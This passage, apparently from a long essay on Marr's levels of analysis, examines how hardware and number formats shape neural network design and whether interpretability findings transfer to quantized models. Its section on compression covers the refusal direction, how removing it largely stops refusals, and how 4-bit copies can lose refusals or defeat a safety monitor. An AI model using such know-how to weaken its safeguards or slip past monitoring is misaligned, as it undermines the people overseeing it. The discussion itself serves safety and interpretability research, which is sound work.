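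A transformer has no such chain during training. Each layer processes all the tokens of a text together, so 4,096 tokens become one matrix with 4,096 rows, and the chip does a few large matrix-matrix products. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, gives this as a main reason for abandoning recurrence. Transformers are also better than recurrent networks at retrieving details from far back in a text, so hardware explains only part of their success.

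Attention has a memory problem of its own, because it compares every token with every other. For a text of 8,192 tokens, that is about 67 million scores, or 134 megabytes in BF16, for each attention head in each layer. An ordinary kernel writes these scores to the GPU's main memory and then reads them back. FlashAttention, the kernel involved in the GPT-2 training failures, never stores the whole table. Tri Dao and colleagues, who published it in 2022, made its blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory. It keeps a running total, along with the highest score so far, m. If a new block contains a higher score, m′, the kernel multiplies the old total by

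e^(m − m′)

before adding the new block.

FlashAttention has to change as the chips do. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) cites four versions, the latest from 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that Nvidia's Blackwell chips doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but not of the softmax's exponentials, which became a bottleneck. The fourth version therefore approximates the exponentials with polynomials instead of relying on the chip's dedicated unit. Nvidia has also eased the bottleneck in hardware. According to *FLAMIA* (2026), its B300 chip computes exponentials at twice the rate of the B200.

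### State-space models and idle arithmetic units

State-space models, such as the Mamba family, return to the idea of a running state, in a form that GPUs can train efficiently. Mamba-2 updates its state by

h_t = α_t h_{t−1} + γ_t B_t x_t,

where α_t and γ_t are numbers and B_t is a vector, all of which depend on the current token. With no activation function between one state and the next, software can expand the whole chain into matrix multiplications over many tokens at once. The designers made α_t a single number, where a more general model would have a matrix, so that the calculation would suit the GPU's matrix units. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write that Mamba-2 gave up some expressive power in exchange for faster, simpler training, and did worse than its predecessor in models matched for the cost of generating text. Here a property of the chip affected the equations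 themselves.

Generating text is harder to speed up. *ReplaySSM* (2026) counts about five operations for each number in Mamba-2's state at each step, while the chip has to read the number and write it back. With b bytes per number, this gives

5/(2b) operations per byte,

or 1.25 in FP16. Batching doesn't help, because each request has its own state.

One version of Mamba-3 uses the idle arithmetic units by replacing the simple state update with a matrix multiplication, which does up to four times as many operations on the same state. Generation takes about as long as before because its speed was limited mostly by memory access. At 1.5 billion parameters, this change raised average accuracy by 1.2 points, and the resulting model scored 2.2 points higher than a comparable transformer. Large developers have so far mostly combined such layers with attention rather than replacing transformers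 entirely.

### Designing the model and the machine together

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published unusually specific accounts of how hardware influenced its models. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the company trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with export rules.

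DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model in which each token uses eight of 256 routed experts. The experts were spread across eight machines, and links between machines were about four times slower than links within one. Sending a token to more machines takes proportionally longer, so the designers restricted each token to experts on at most four machines, which halves the worst-case time. This restriction is part of the model's routing rule, so if a token's eight highest-scoring experts are on six machines, the model has to use some lower-scoring ones instead.

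*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) removed the restriction after the company's engineers found a more efficient way to divide the work among chips. It also calculates how fast the network needs to be. In the larger V4 model, each token sent to an expert requires 6hd operations and 3h bytes of communication, where h is the length of the token's vector and d is the width of the expert. The ratio is

6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte,

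so one gigabyte per second of network speed is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek advises chipmakers to aim for this balance rather than making networks ever faster. It also proposes replacing the model's activation function with one that needs no exponentials or divisions, because these hold up the matrix multiplications.

Memory has had an even larger effect. The KV cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read from it each time it generates a new token. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the cached keys and values into a shorter vector. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) goes further by sharing them between layers and storing them at 4-bit precision.

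| Model | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 516 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 328 KB | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.9 GB |

The last figure leaves out a small cache for the most recent tokens, which does not grow with the length of the text. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better than its predecessor, V4-Flash, with a cache about a quarter the size. Since the new model is also larger, this doesn't rule out that the compression reduces performance.

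### Chips with 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

Chipmakers also adapt to the models. Graphics and scientific computing had little use for 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, but neural networks often work well with them, so recent AI chips include circuits for these formats. When DeepSeek trained V3 partly in 8 bits, Zhao and colleagues found that Nvidia's chips added up the products with too little precision and had no efficient way to apply a separate scale to each small group of numbers. They recommended fixing both problems and noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips now support scaled groups directly.

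Developers sometimes adopt a number format before chips can compute faster with it. DeepSeek-V4 stores the weights of its routed experts in 4 bits, although existing chips multiply them by 8-bit activations no faster than they would multiply 8-bit weights. DeepSeek says future hardware could in theory make this multiplication a third more efficient.

Different number formats also suit different chips. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes a 4-bit format for Huawei's Ascend chips, in which 64 numbers share a main scale. Each processing element in the chip reads 256 bits at a time, or 64 four-bit numbers. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, uses groups of 16, so an Ascend element would have to handle four groups, each with its own scale. The paper did not measure whether HiFloat4 is faster or saves power. The choice of format can also change how training goes.

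### Mortal computation

All these designs assume that developers can copy a model's weights to another chip. In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving this up. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes his definition of mortal computation, in which the weights are useful only on the device that learned them, so what the network has learned "dies with the hardware". Ordinary computation is "immortal" because the same weights work on any copy of the hardware.

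Analog chips are attractive because they can use little energy. An analog chip can store each weight as the conductance of a tiny component and represent each input as a voltage. The current through the component is the product of the two, and currents that meet in a wire add up, so the circuit performs matrix multiplication. But no two components are exactly alike. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) explains that the weights a chip holds differ from the intended ones, which lowers accuracy, and that they may drift over time. Hinton suggested letting each device learn for itself, so that learning adapts to its peculiarities. In a passage quoted in *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), he wrote that this may be the only way to run a trillion-parameter network on a few watts.

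*Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) points out that backpropagation requires an exact description of the calculation that produced the output. Nobody has that description for an analog chip with unknown flaws, so Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which runs the network on real examples and on false ones. Each layer adjusts its own weights to be more active for the real examples and less active for the false ones, without needing information about what happens in other layers.

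Progress has been modest. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) reports training small classifiers on memristors, components whose resistance stores a weight. In one task, the hardware learned to classify bears using features from a network already trained elsewhere. In the experiments with several layers, software did the multiplications and the memristors only stored and updated the weights. One engineering problem is that converting analog signals to digital ones can use more energy than the analog calculation.

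*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) observes that many brain-inspired learning rules suit analog hardware but do not necessarily match backpropagation on digital chips. Backpropagation may be winning a hardware lottery because the available machines are digital, or it may simply be the better algorithm. Nobody has built an analog machine large enough to test which explanation is right.

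Mortal computation would also be an exception to the usual form of multiple realizability. Copying the weights to a second device would not reproduce the first one's behaviour. Thompson saw a mild version of this with his evolved circuit. The second device could still learn the same task, but with different weights.

### Can anyone show that a better algorithm lost?

To prove that a better algorithm lost because of hardware, researchers would have to know how it would have performed on hardware that suited it, which Hooker acknowledges is hard to model. Deep learning is a persuasive example because suitable hardware did eventually arrive. There is no such evidence for algorithms that are still waiting for it. With good kernels, capsule networks might have beaten convolutional networks, or they might have failed anyway.

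DeepSeek provides a smaller but better-documented example. Zhao and colleagues tested LogFMT, a number format that stores the logarithms of activations, for sending data between chips. In trials on models of about 7 billion parameters, its 8-bit version gave better training accuracy than the two standard 8-bit floating-point formats. They abandoned it because GPUs compute logarithms and exponentials too slowly, and converting the numbers could have added 50–100% overhead. However, LogFMT is a minor component, and its advantage might not have held in a much larger model.

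One can object that "better" has no meaning apart from the resources an algorithm uses. An algorithm that moves 100 times as much data is worse for anyone who pays for the electricity. Marr accepted that the best way to compute a Fourier transform depends on the equipment. The objection is strongest where the limit comes from physics. Moving data takes time and energy in any machine, so an algorithm that moves less of it has a lasting advantage. The objection is weaker where the limit is an accident of history or policy. For example, DeepSeek's restriction on experts reflected the speed of particular network links, and it disappeared in the next generation.

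*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that the hardware lottery can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on ideas that already work on existing machines, though it can delay other ideas. Researchers can also design algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends. Doing so gives manufacturers a reason to build those chips.

New software can also change the outcome. *Campaign Diagrams* (2026) shows that combining several steps of a Mamba model, so that intermediate results stay on the chip, removes much of its memory bottleneck. *Mamba-Family State-Space Model Kernels on a Programmable CGLA* (2026) lists several experimental chips for these models. But popular algorithms benefit much more from new software and chips than unpopular ones. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop,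 and a company will rarely spend that much on an algorithm that hardly anyone uses. Transformers got four versions of FlashAttention within about four years because so many people were already running them.

"Decide" is therefore too strong, but reading (d) is false. Hardware clearly influenced Mamba-2's state update and DeepSeek-V3's routing rule, since their designers gave it as the reason.

### Moving a finished model to another chip

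An algorithm designed around one chip can still run on others. For example, engineers can run a model designed around Nvidia's chips on Huawei's. The failure of reading (d) therefore does not count against reading (b), multiple realizability.

In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) describes the work needed to run two models based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910 chips. The models needed twelve changes to the server software, and Yu had to switch off several features that would have made them faster. In one fault, the software merged several parallel streams of data whenever it passed them from one group of chips to the next, which corrupted the output without any error message. After the repairs, one of the models, which also reads images, scored 48.0% and 57.8% on two tests of questions with pictures, matching or exceeding the reference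 version.

A language model's original design still affects how fast it runs on other hardware. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running that model on older AMD chips that have no 4-bit arithmetic. The software has to unpack the 4-bit weights before using them, which takes extra time.

DeepSeek now runs V4.1-Flash for its users on Huawei's Ascend chips as part of its normal operations, and it has released the code it uses to do so, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Shan and Patel explain in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs, while Huawei needs a leading AI developer to show what its chips can do.

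*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers do well at running finished models but struggle with training them. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend chips for the later stages of training DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, 2026). DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips as well (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). If it does, the designers will have to choose number formats, expert sizes and routing rules with Huawei's circuits in mind, and V5 may differ from the model they would have built for Nvidia's.

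## Does an explanation of a network's internals hold on other hardware or at other precision?

To explain a model's internals, researchers need software that can record and change its activations, such as the library pyvene, and they often run the original 16-bit or 32-bit weights. Users may be using a 4-bit copy of the model that runs in a different program on a different chip. Suppose researchers find that a model refuses a request when its activations lie far enough along a certain direction. Anyone who relies on that finding to judge whether the model is safe needs to know whether it also holds for the copy people use.

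### Swapping values between runs

To check this, researchers need a way to test whether an explanation is true of a particular running model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give a formal test in *Causal Abstraction*. They treat the network and the proposed algorithm as two causal models, each made of variables and rules for computing them. An experimenter can intervene on either model by setting a variable to a chosen value and letting the rest of the model run as usual.

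One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. A second map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(A, ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where N is the network and A the algorithm. On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network and then translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same place.

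This is stricter than comparing outputs. One program for adding three numbers a, b and c might compute a + b first, and another might compute b + c first. They always give the same total, but forcing the value of a + b affects only the first program in the expected way.

Experimenters usually take the forced value from another run, which is called an interchange intervention. They run the network on a source input, record some activations, and paste them into a run on a different input, called the base. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over n such swaps is

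IIA = (1/n) Σ_k 1[network's output after swap k = algorithm's output after swap k].

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means that the algorithm abstracts the network exactly, and a lower score measures how closely the algorithm approximates it.

### An adder that rounds

The number format can affect this score, as in a toy network that adds three digits, a, b and c. Its hidden unit stores h = 256 + a + b, and its output is h − 256 + c. The proposed algorithm computes S = a + b and then S + c, so h maps to S by S = h − 256.

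Between 256 and 512, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 2 apart, so the hidden unit can hold only even numbers. In the table, the base input has c = 4, and the experimenter pastes in h from three different sources.

| S in the source run | Stored h in FP16 | Stored h in BF16 | Algorithm's output | FP16 output | BF16 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 263 | 264 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 8 | 264 | 264 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
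| 9 | 265 | 264 | 13 | 13 | 12 |

BF16 arithmetic gives the wrong result for every pair of digits with an odd sum, which is half of all pairs. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore 50% in BF16 and 100% in FP16, although the weights and equations are the same.

The result also depends on how exact the explanation is. If the explanation is only that the network adds to within 1, both formats score 100%. Geiger and colleagues give a similar example of an approximate description, an adder that handles only multiples of ten. If every number is rounded down to a multiple of ten, including the exact adder's sum, the coarse adder's sum is ten too low in the 45% of cases where the dropped digits add up to ten or more. The two adders therefore differ by 4.5 on average.

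### When are two implementations interchangeable?

We can therefore call two implementations interchangeable relative to an explanation if the explanation passes the test equally well on both. For example, the FP16 and BF16 adders are interchangeable relative to "adds to within 1" but not relative to "adds".

Equal scores alone are weak evidence that an explanation still holds. As with flipped answers, two copies of a model could both score 90% but fail on different swaps, so researchers should compare them swap by swap.

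Researchers also have to decide whether to reuse the BF16 model's map on the 4-bit copy or fit a new one. Reusing the map tests whether the same activations still play the same role, while fitting a new one tests only whether the algorithm is present somewhere in the copy. The algorithm could still be present but use different activations, and a safety monitor that reads the original ones would then stop working.

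A change of chip or kernel should affect IIA much less than compression does, because the score changes only if the network's final answer changes. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, changing the batch size in BF16 altered the most likely token at about 1% of steps. If near-ties between the top tokens are as common in runs with swapped activations as in ordinary text, the same effect would change the answer in about 1% of swaps. The rate could be higher, because swapped activations can put a model in an unusual state and make it less certain.

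Researchers can also compare two networks without knowing what algorithm either one uses. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) made variants of each network by altering parts that do not matter for the task. If the two networks' variants can't be distinguished by their internal representations, the networks probably share an explanation. Sun and Toneva tested this on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the families use different circuits for the task. The same method could compare a BF16 model with its 4-bit copy, though Sun and Toneva compared only different models.

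### Can any algorithm be made to fit any network?

The test depends on which maps researchers allow. A concept usually involves many neurons, so researchers generally apply an invertible map φ to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations. In most studies φ is linear, typically a rotation.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a restriction on the map φ, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of almost any network that performs it. The main assumption is that each layer keeps all the information about the input. A flexible enough φ can then work out the input from the activations, compute whatever variables the algorithm needs, and choose new activations that make the later layers give the required answer. Because φ carries out the algorithm's computation,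 the network only has to be capable of producing each answer.

They also showed that training can find such maps. For sentences about two people, they tested an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. With non-linear maps, its IIA reached 100% on language models with random weights. It was also high for trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, a larger model's IIA rose during training roughly in step with its ability to do the task.

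This would make a test of transfer between precisions almost worthless if researchers fitted a new, highly flexible map to the 4-bit copy, because the explanation could pass regardless of what compression had done to the model. Sutter and colleagues' proof that untrained transformers keep all the information about their input assumes exact real numbers, so in principle a coarse format could give two inputs the same activations. But a vector of 4,096 numbers with 4 bits each has 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible values, so such collisions are probably rare and rounding does little to stop the explanation from passing.

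Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, which concluded that physical systems implement computations trivially if the definition is loose enough. They answer that a network may implement an algorithm in this minimal sense even if the algorithm doesn't explain much. They argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training. They cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would perform well on changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

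Sutter and colleagues' own results support this answer, because their non-linear map scored poorly on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. But the maps did work on new examples of the same kind as the training data, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed this failure. Geiger, Harding and Icard also write that such maps could not be learned even with powerful non-linear networks, but on a simpler task, Sutter and colleagues found this for only one of the three algorithms they tried.

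A change of number format can be one of the new conditions. Researchers could fit a map on the BF16 model, freeze it, and test whether it still predicts the results of swaps in the 4-bit copy. Because the map is frozen, it cannot adapt to the copy, so accurate predictions would be good evidence both for the explanation and for its transfer.

### The refusal direction after compression

The studies of compressed models mostly check whether a known internal feature is still there, which is a simpler test because it doesn't involve swapping anything. The best-studied feature is the refusal direction, usually calculated as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction largely stops the model from refusing.

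Kadadekar found that some compressed models refuse far less often, and measured the cosine between the refusal directions before and after compression. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and, in a space with thousands of dimensions, close to 0 for unrelated ones. It stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ version, including one whose refusal rate had fallen by 68 percentage points. Kadadekar cites earlier work by Chhabra and Khalili that also found the direction largely intact in compressed models that refused less.

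A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees, so the directions were close but not necessarily identical. The cosine also doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors. Suppose a model refuses when its activation along the refusal direction exceeds 5. Harmful requests average 5.3 before compression and 4.8 afterwards, while harmless ones average 1.0 and then 0.9. The difference between the averages still points the same way, so the cosine is 1, but the typical harmful request now falls below the threshold. Kadadekar did not test the size of the activations and suggests doing so in future work.

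The test also covered only 17 model versions. Across them, the cosine had a correlation of −0.14 with a measure of how much the wording of refusals had changed. With so few versions, only a correlation stronger than about 0.48 would have been statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

That measure of wording identified the unsafe versions better than any measurement of the models' internals. It tracks features such as how much the openings of a model's refusals vary and how long the refusals are. Of 45 compressed versions, it flagged all ten that had lost refusals but kept all or nearly all of their quality, and it left 23 in a low-risk group. Kadadekar tuned it on the same 45 versions, so it may work less well on others.

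### Internal recognition of danger

*Silent Alarm* examines a different internal signal, whether a model recognizes a request as dangerous before it starts to answer. The study uses a "Jacobian lens", which estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the final layer and translates the result into words the model is ready to use. For each request, the researchers counted words related to safety, such as words about risk or illegality, among the top 100 in every layer. With T as the total count, they then calculated

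P[T(dangerous request) > T(harmless request)],

which is 1 if the counts separate the two kinds of request perfectly and 0.5 if they do no better than chance. The harmless requests contained alarming words, so vocabulary alone would not separate them.

| Model | Separation, BF16 | Separation, 4 bits | Harmful responses, BF16 | Harmful responses, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
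| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

At 8 bits, the separation changed by at most 0.011. At 4 bits, it fell noticeably only in the smallest model, but that model's share of harmful responses also went down slightly. No model's refusal rate changed by more than 3.5 points.

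*Silent Alarm* also counted words that suggest willingness to comply. In three Qwen models, these became relatively more common on dangerous requests at 4 bits, and the researchers conclude that this is the main weakness of quantized models. Their behavioural results do not support that conclusion, because harmful responses did not increase at 4 bits in any of the six models. The study therefore found some internal change with hardly any change in behaviour, whereas Kadadekar found a large change in behaviour with little change in an internal measure. These findings don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different 4-bit methods and mostly different models.

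The last row of the table is evidence that the refusal direction matters, since the model without it almost never refuses. At 4 bits, that model recovered a little of its ability to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. The researchers suggest that removing the direction requires a precise edit to the weights, and that rounding partly undoes this edit. This would resemble the way unlearned knowledge returns after a model is compressed.

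### Neurons, learned features and self-explanations

Explanations can also refer to individual neurons. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) scores how much each neuron contributes to recalling a fact in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, and compares the scores of the top 300 neurons across quantization methods. This comparison is more detailed than one based on a single direction. But a small change elsewhere in the model could reverse its answer without changing a neuron's score.

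Many researchers now describe models with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of features from recorded activations. A typical feature has the value

f = max(0, w·h + b),

where h is the activation vector and w and b are learned. Because of the cutoff at zero, a feature can transfer well on average and still fail on particular inputs. If w·h + b is 0.02 in BF16 and rounding lowers it by 0.03, the feature disappears. To test transfer, researchers could train the autoencoder on BF16 activations, run it unchanged on the 4-bit model, and record how well it reconstructs the activations and which features switch on or off. They should also check that strengthening or removing a feature affects the text in the same way in both models. A feature can keep appearing in the right places after the later layers have stopped responding to it.

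A model's own account of its answers is a less direct kind of explanation. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found that quantization generally made these accounts moderately worse, by up to 4.4%. No quantization method was consistently best at preserving task performance, the quality of the accounts and their faithfulness to how the model worked.

### A correct explanation with a small margin

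If a feature survives compression but the behaviour it was supposed to explain does not, the explanation may have been incomplete. Removing the refusal direction stops a model from refusing, which shows that the direction is necessary for refusal but not that it is sufficient. Refusal may also depend on other features or on later layers that compression damaged.

Another possibility is that the explanation identified the right cause, but the cause's effect depended on a small margin. A tiny network in the 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues can illustrate this. It takes two pairs of bits and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The first layer computes whether each pair differs, with p = |x₁ − x₂| and q = |x₃ − x₄|. The rest of the network computes

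y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

and answers "no" if y is above zero. The obvious algorithm, which checks each pair and then compares the results, is an exact abstraction of this network.

Suppose we now store the weights in 4 bits, with a step of 1/7 so that the largest weight, 1, is seven steps. The weight 0.99 is 6.93 steps, so it rounds to seven steps, which is 1. The other weights are all 0, 1 or −1, so they do not change.

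| Pairs | p, q | y, original | y, 8 bits | y, 4 bits | Right answer | 4-bit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Neither matches | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Only one matches | 1, 0 | 0.01 | about 0.008 | 0 | no | yes |

The 4-bit network always answers "yes" and is wrong on half of the 16 possible inputs. The features p and q are unchanged, so a researcher who checked only these would conclude that the explanation transfers perfectly. Swapping p and q between runs would reveal the fault, because the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) falls from 100% to 50%. The original explanation was correct for the original network, but it left out the fact that the answer "no" depended on a margin of 0.01.

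To investigate why a real model's 4-bit copy no longer refuses a harmful request, experimenters could record the BF16 model's activations as it refuses that request. They would then paste these activations into the 4-bit copy as it processes the same request. If pasting only the component along the refusal direction restores the refusal, compression probably weakened a correctly identified cause. If the refusal returns only when they paste the whole activation vector, other features matter too. If pasting the whole vector also fails, the fault lies in the later layers, as in the toy network.

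A small margin would not easily explain the largest losses Kadadekar measured. For refusals to fall by 68 points, either most harmful requests were already close to the threshold, or compression pushed many of them a long way in the same direction. Measuring each request's activation along the refusal direction before and after compression would show which explanation is right.

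## Do these cases refute the independence of levels?

A case can count against the independence of levels only if it violates a kind of independence that someone has claimed. Marr claimed less independence than his critics often suppose, and his reasons for separating the levels had little to do with whether hardware can change a result.

### Why Marr separated the levels

Marr wanted researchers to stop treating a description of the parts as an explanation. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since the shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who also knows some aerodynamics. In the conversation that ends his book, he said it would be hopelessly difficult to understand the fast Fourier transform by following the transistors of an IBM 370 as it computed one. He also thought that almost all the early network models of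 stereo vision computed the wrong thing because their designers had neglected the top level and not worked out exactly what the task required.

The same description of a task can also apply to very different devices. Marr printed a cross-section of a retina and the circuit diagram of a chip next to a formula for filtering an image. He believed that the retina carried out roughly this calculation. Engineers had built the chip to do the same.

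These reasons can hold even if hardware sometimes affects a result. Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), called the levels only "nearly independent". Marr imagined an objector asking what happens if neurons can't easily carry out the best theory of a task but can carry out a cruder one. He agreed that this could happen, and thought it already had in how people judge an object's shape from its shading. A computer can solve the proper equations in simple cases, but people are poor at the task and may rely on simpler assumptions. Marr still thought the better theory was worth having, because it would help researchers find the cruder one.

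Marr's firmest claim is about the boundary between the task and everything below it. Number formats, kernels and batch sizes involve the lower boundary, between the algorithm and its implementation, about which he claimed much less. Shagrir and Bechtel defend Marr's scheme in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, but say that if any two levels belong together, they are the algorithm and its implementation, because both describe the inside of the mechanism.

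### Many levels that constrain one another

Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski (1988), in *What Is Computational Neuroscience?*, doubt that anyone could work out the brain's algorithms without studying neurons. Many algorithms could perform a given task, and behavioural evidence does not narrow them down enough. Evolution modifies what already exists, so its solution may look nothing like an engineer's. The algorithm must also be fast, because an animal that takes several minutes to decide whether to flee will not survive. Churchland and colleagues accept that any systematic procedure could in principle run on many kinds of machine, but they think this reveals little about which procedure the brain uses. Of the four readings, they accept (b), multiple realizability, but reject (d), the claim that hardware does not influence which algorithms come to exist, and (a), separate study, as a research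 strategy.

Churchland and Sejnowski have also argued that the brain has many more than three levels. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a blog post about Marr and the linguist Noam Chomsky, lists some of them: systems, which contain areas, which contain networks, which contain neurons. At each level, one can ask what a component does and how its parts do it. The post concludes that algorithm and implementation can't be neatly separated, because not every procedure runs on every machine.

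McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, explains that counting levels causes trouble because moving from one of Marr's levels to the next combines two separate changes. The change of grain breaks a component into smaller ones. The change of context shifts the description from a component's role in the whole system to its own properties. For example, a valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Calling it a choke instead of a valve adds context without changing the grain.

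McClamrock therefore gives up the idea of exactly three levels. A system may have any number of levels of organization, and researchers have to find out how many. At each level they can ask what the structure is, what its parts contribute to the whole, and how its basic operations are implemented.

This view suits language models better than a single division into algorithm and hardware. A network's equations treat matrix multiplication as a basic operation, which a kernel implements. The kernel is itself an algorithm for dividing up sums, and the chip's instructions implement it. As McClamrock notes, one level can be implemented by more software. Much of what looks like a hardware effect, including the influence of batch size, arises in the software between the equations and the chip.

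### What each level adds

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, reply to critics who would drop one level or merge it with another. They argue that the top level explains why a mechanism computes one function rather than another. For example, a network in the brainstem converts eye-velocity signals into eye-position signals by integration. The reason it integrates lies outside the network, because the eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity.

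The algorithmic level describes patterns of organization that work in different materials. For example, two components that inhibit each other can act as a switch that turns on only when the input is strong and stays on until the input falls much lower. Biologists found this pattern in gene regulation and showed with models that it works over a broad range of settings, whatever the two components are.

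Bechtel and Shagrir accept that some implementations will not meet the conditions an algorithm needs, and that many features of behaviour come from implementation details. They therefore defend (a) and (b) but not (c), the claim that hardware adds nothing to prediction once the algorithm is known. Their switch also comes with a range of settings in which it works. The published equations of a language model usually include no such range, so they omit the precision below which the model stops refusing harmful requests or starts to recall what it was trained to forget.

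Pillow's 2024 article grew out of a debate at the University of Cambridge with Máté Lengyel, who wrote a companion article defending Marr's levels as a framework for neuroscience. *Blueprints of the Mind* describes Lengyel's approach as pluralistic and says it extends Marr's insight to current research.

Besides questioning the independence of the levels, Pillow complains that Marr favoured the top one. Theories of what the brain needs to compute did not lead neuroscientists to expect grid cells, neurons that help track an animal's position. Pillow also finds the levels a poor way to sort research, because a recurrent network model of the brain could belong to any of the three, depending on how one frames the problem.

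Pillow adds that deep learning fits badly with separate levels, because a network's abilities depend on its architecture and learning rule. But both are part of the network's equations, so their importance is not evidence that the way those equations are implemented matters. Pillow agrees that algorithm and hardware separate easily in digital computers, and the debate with Lengyel was about brains. For a neural network on a chip, the question is instead whether the separation that engineers built into the computer still holds when the program was produced by training.

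### Why conventional computers fit the picture

In *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, Chirimuuta (2022) argues that Marr's levels suit machines because they match the way engineers make them. The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that engineers first describe what a machine should do, then plan in the abstract how it will do it, and then build it. Churchland and colleagues make the related point that people build the link between physical states and numbers into a computer but have to discover it in a brain.

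Engineers also keep the layers of a computer independent by specifying what each layer must deliver to the one above. In TTL, an older family of logic chips, a gate must output at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1. It must read any input up to 0.8 volts as a 0 and any input of 2.0 volts or more as a 1. Interference of up to 0.4 volts therefore doesn't change the bit the next gate reads, and that gate's output is again within the stricter limits.

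Higher layers have similar rules. The usual standard for floating-point arithmetic specifies the result of a single addition down to the last bit, and a chip that is supposed to follow the standard but gives a different result is faulty. Engineers maintain the independence between levels in a computer. Programmers can ignore the transistors because someone else is responsible for making them work correctly.

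The equations of a neural network contain exact sums of thousands of products of real numbers. No layer of the computer is specified to compute such sums exactly, so the equations fall outside this chain of specifications. The standard covers each addition but not the order in which a kernel does them, and the kernel's developers usually promise only a result within some tolerance. What the machine is specified to compute therefore differs from the equations even before training begins.

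### What training rewards

An engineer can test each layer against its own specification, but training uses only a score for the output of the whole running system. If some weights scored well by relying on a quirk of the arithmetic, training would not penalize them for it. Training therefore does not enforce a boundary between the algorithm and the hardware.

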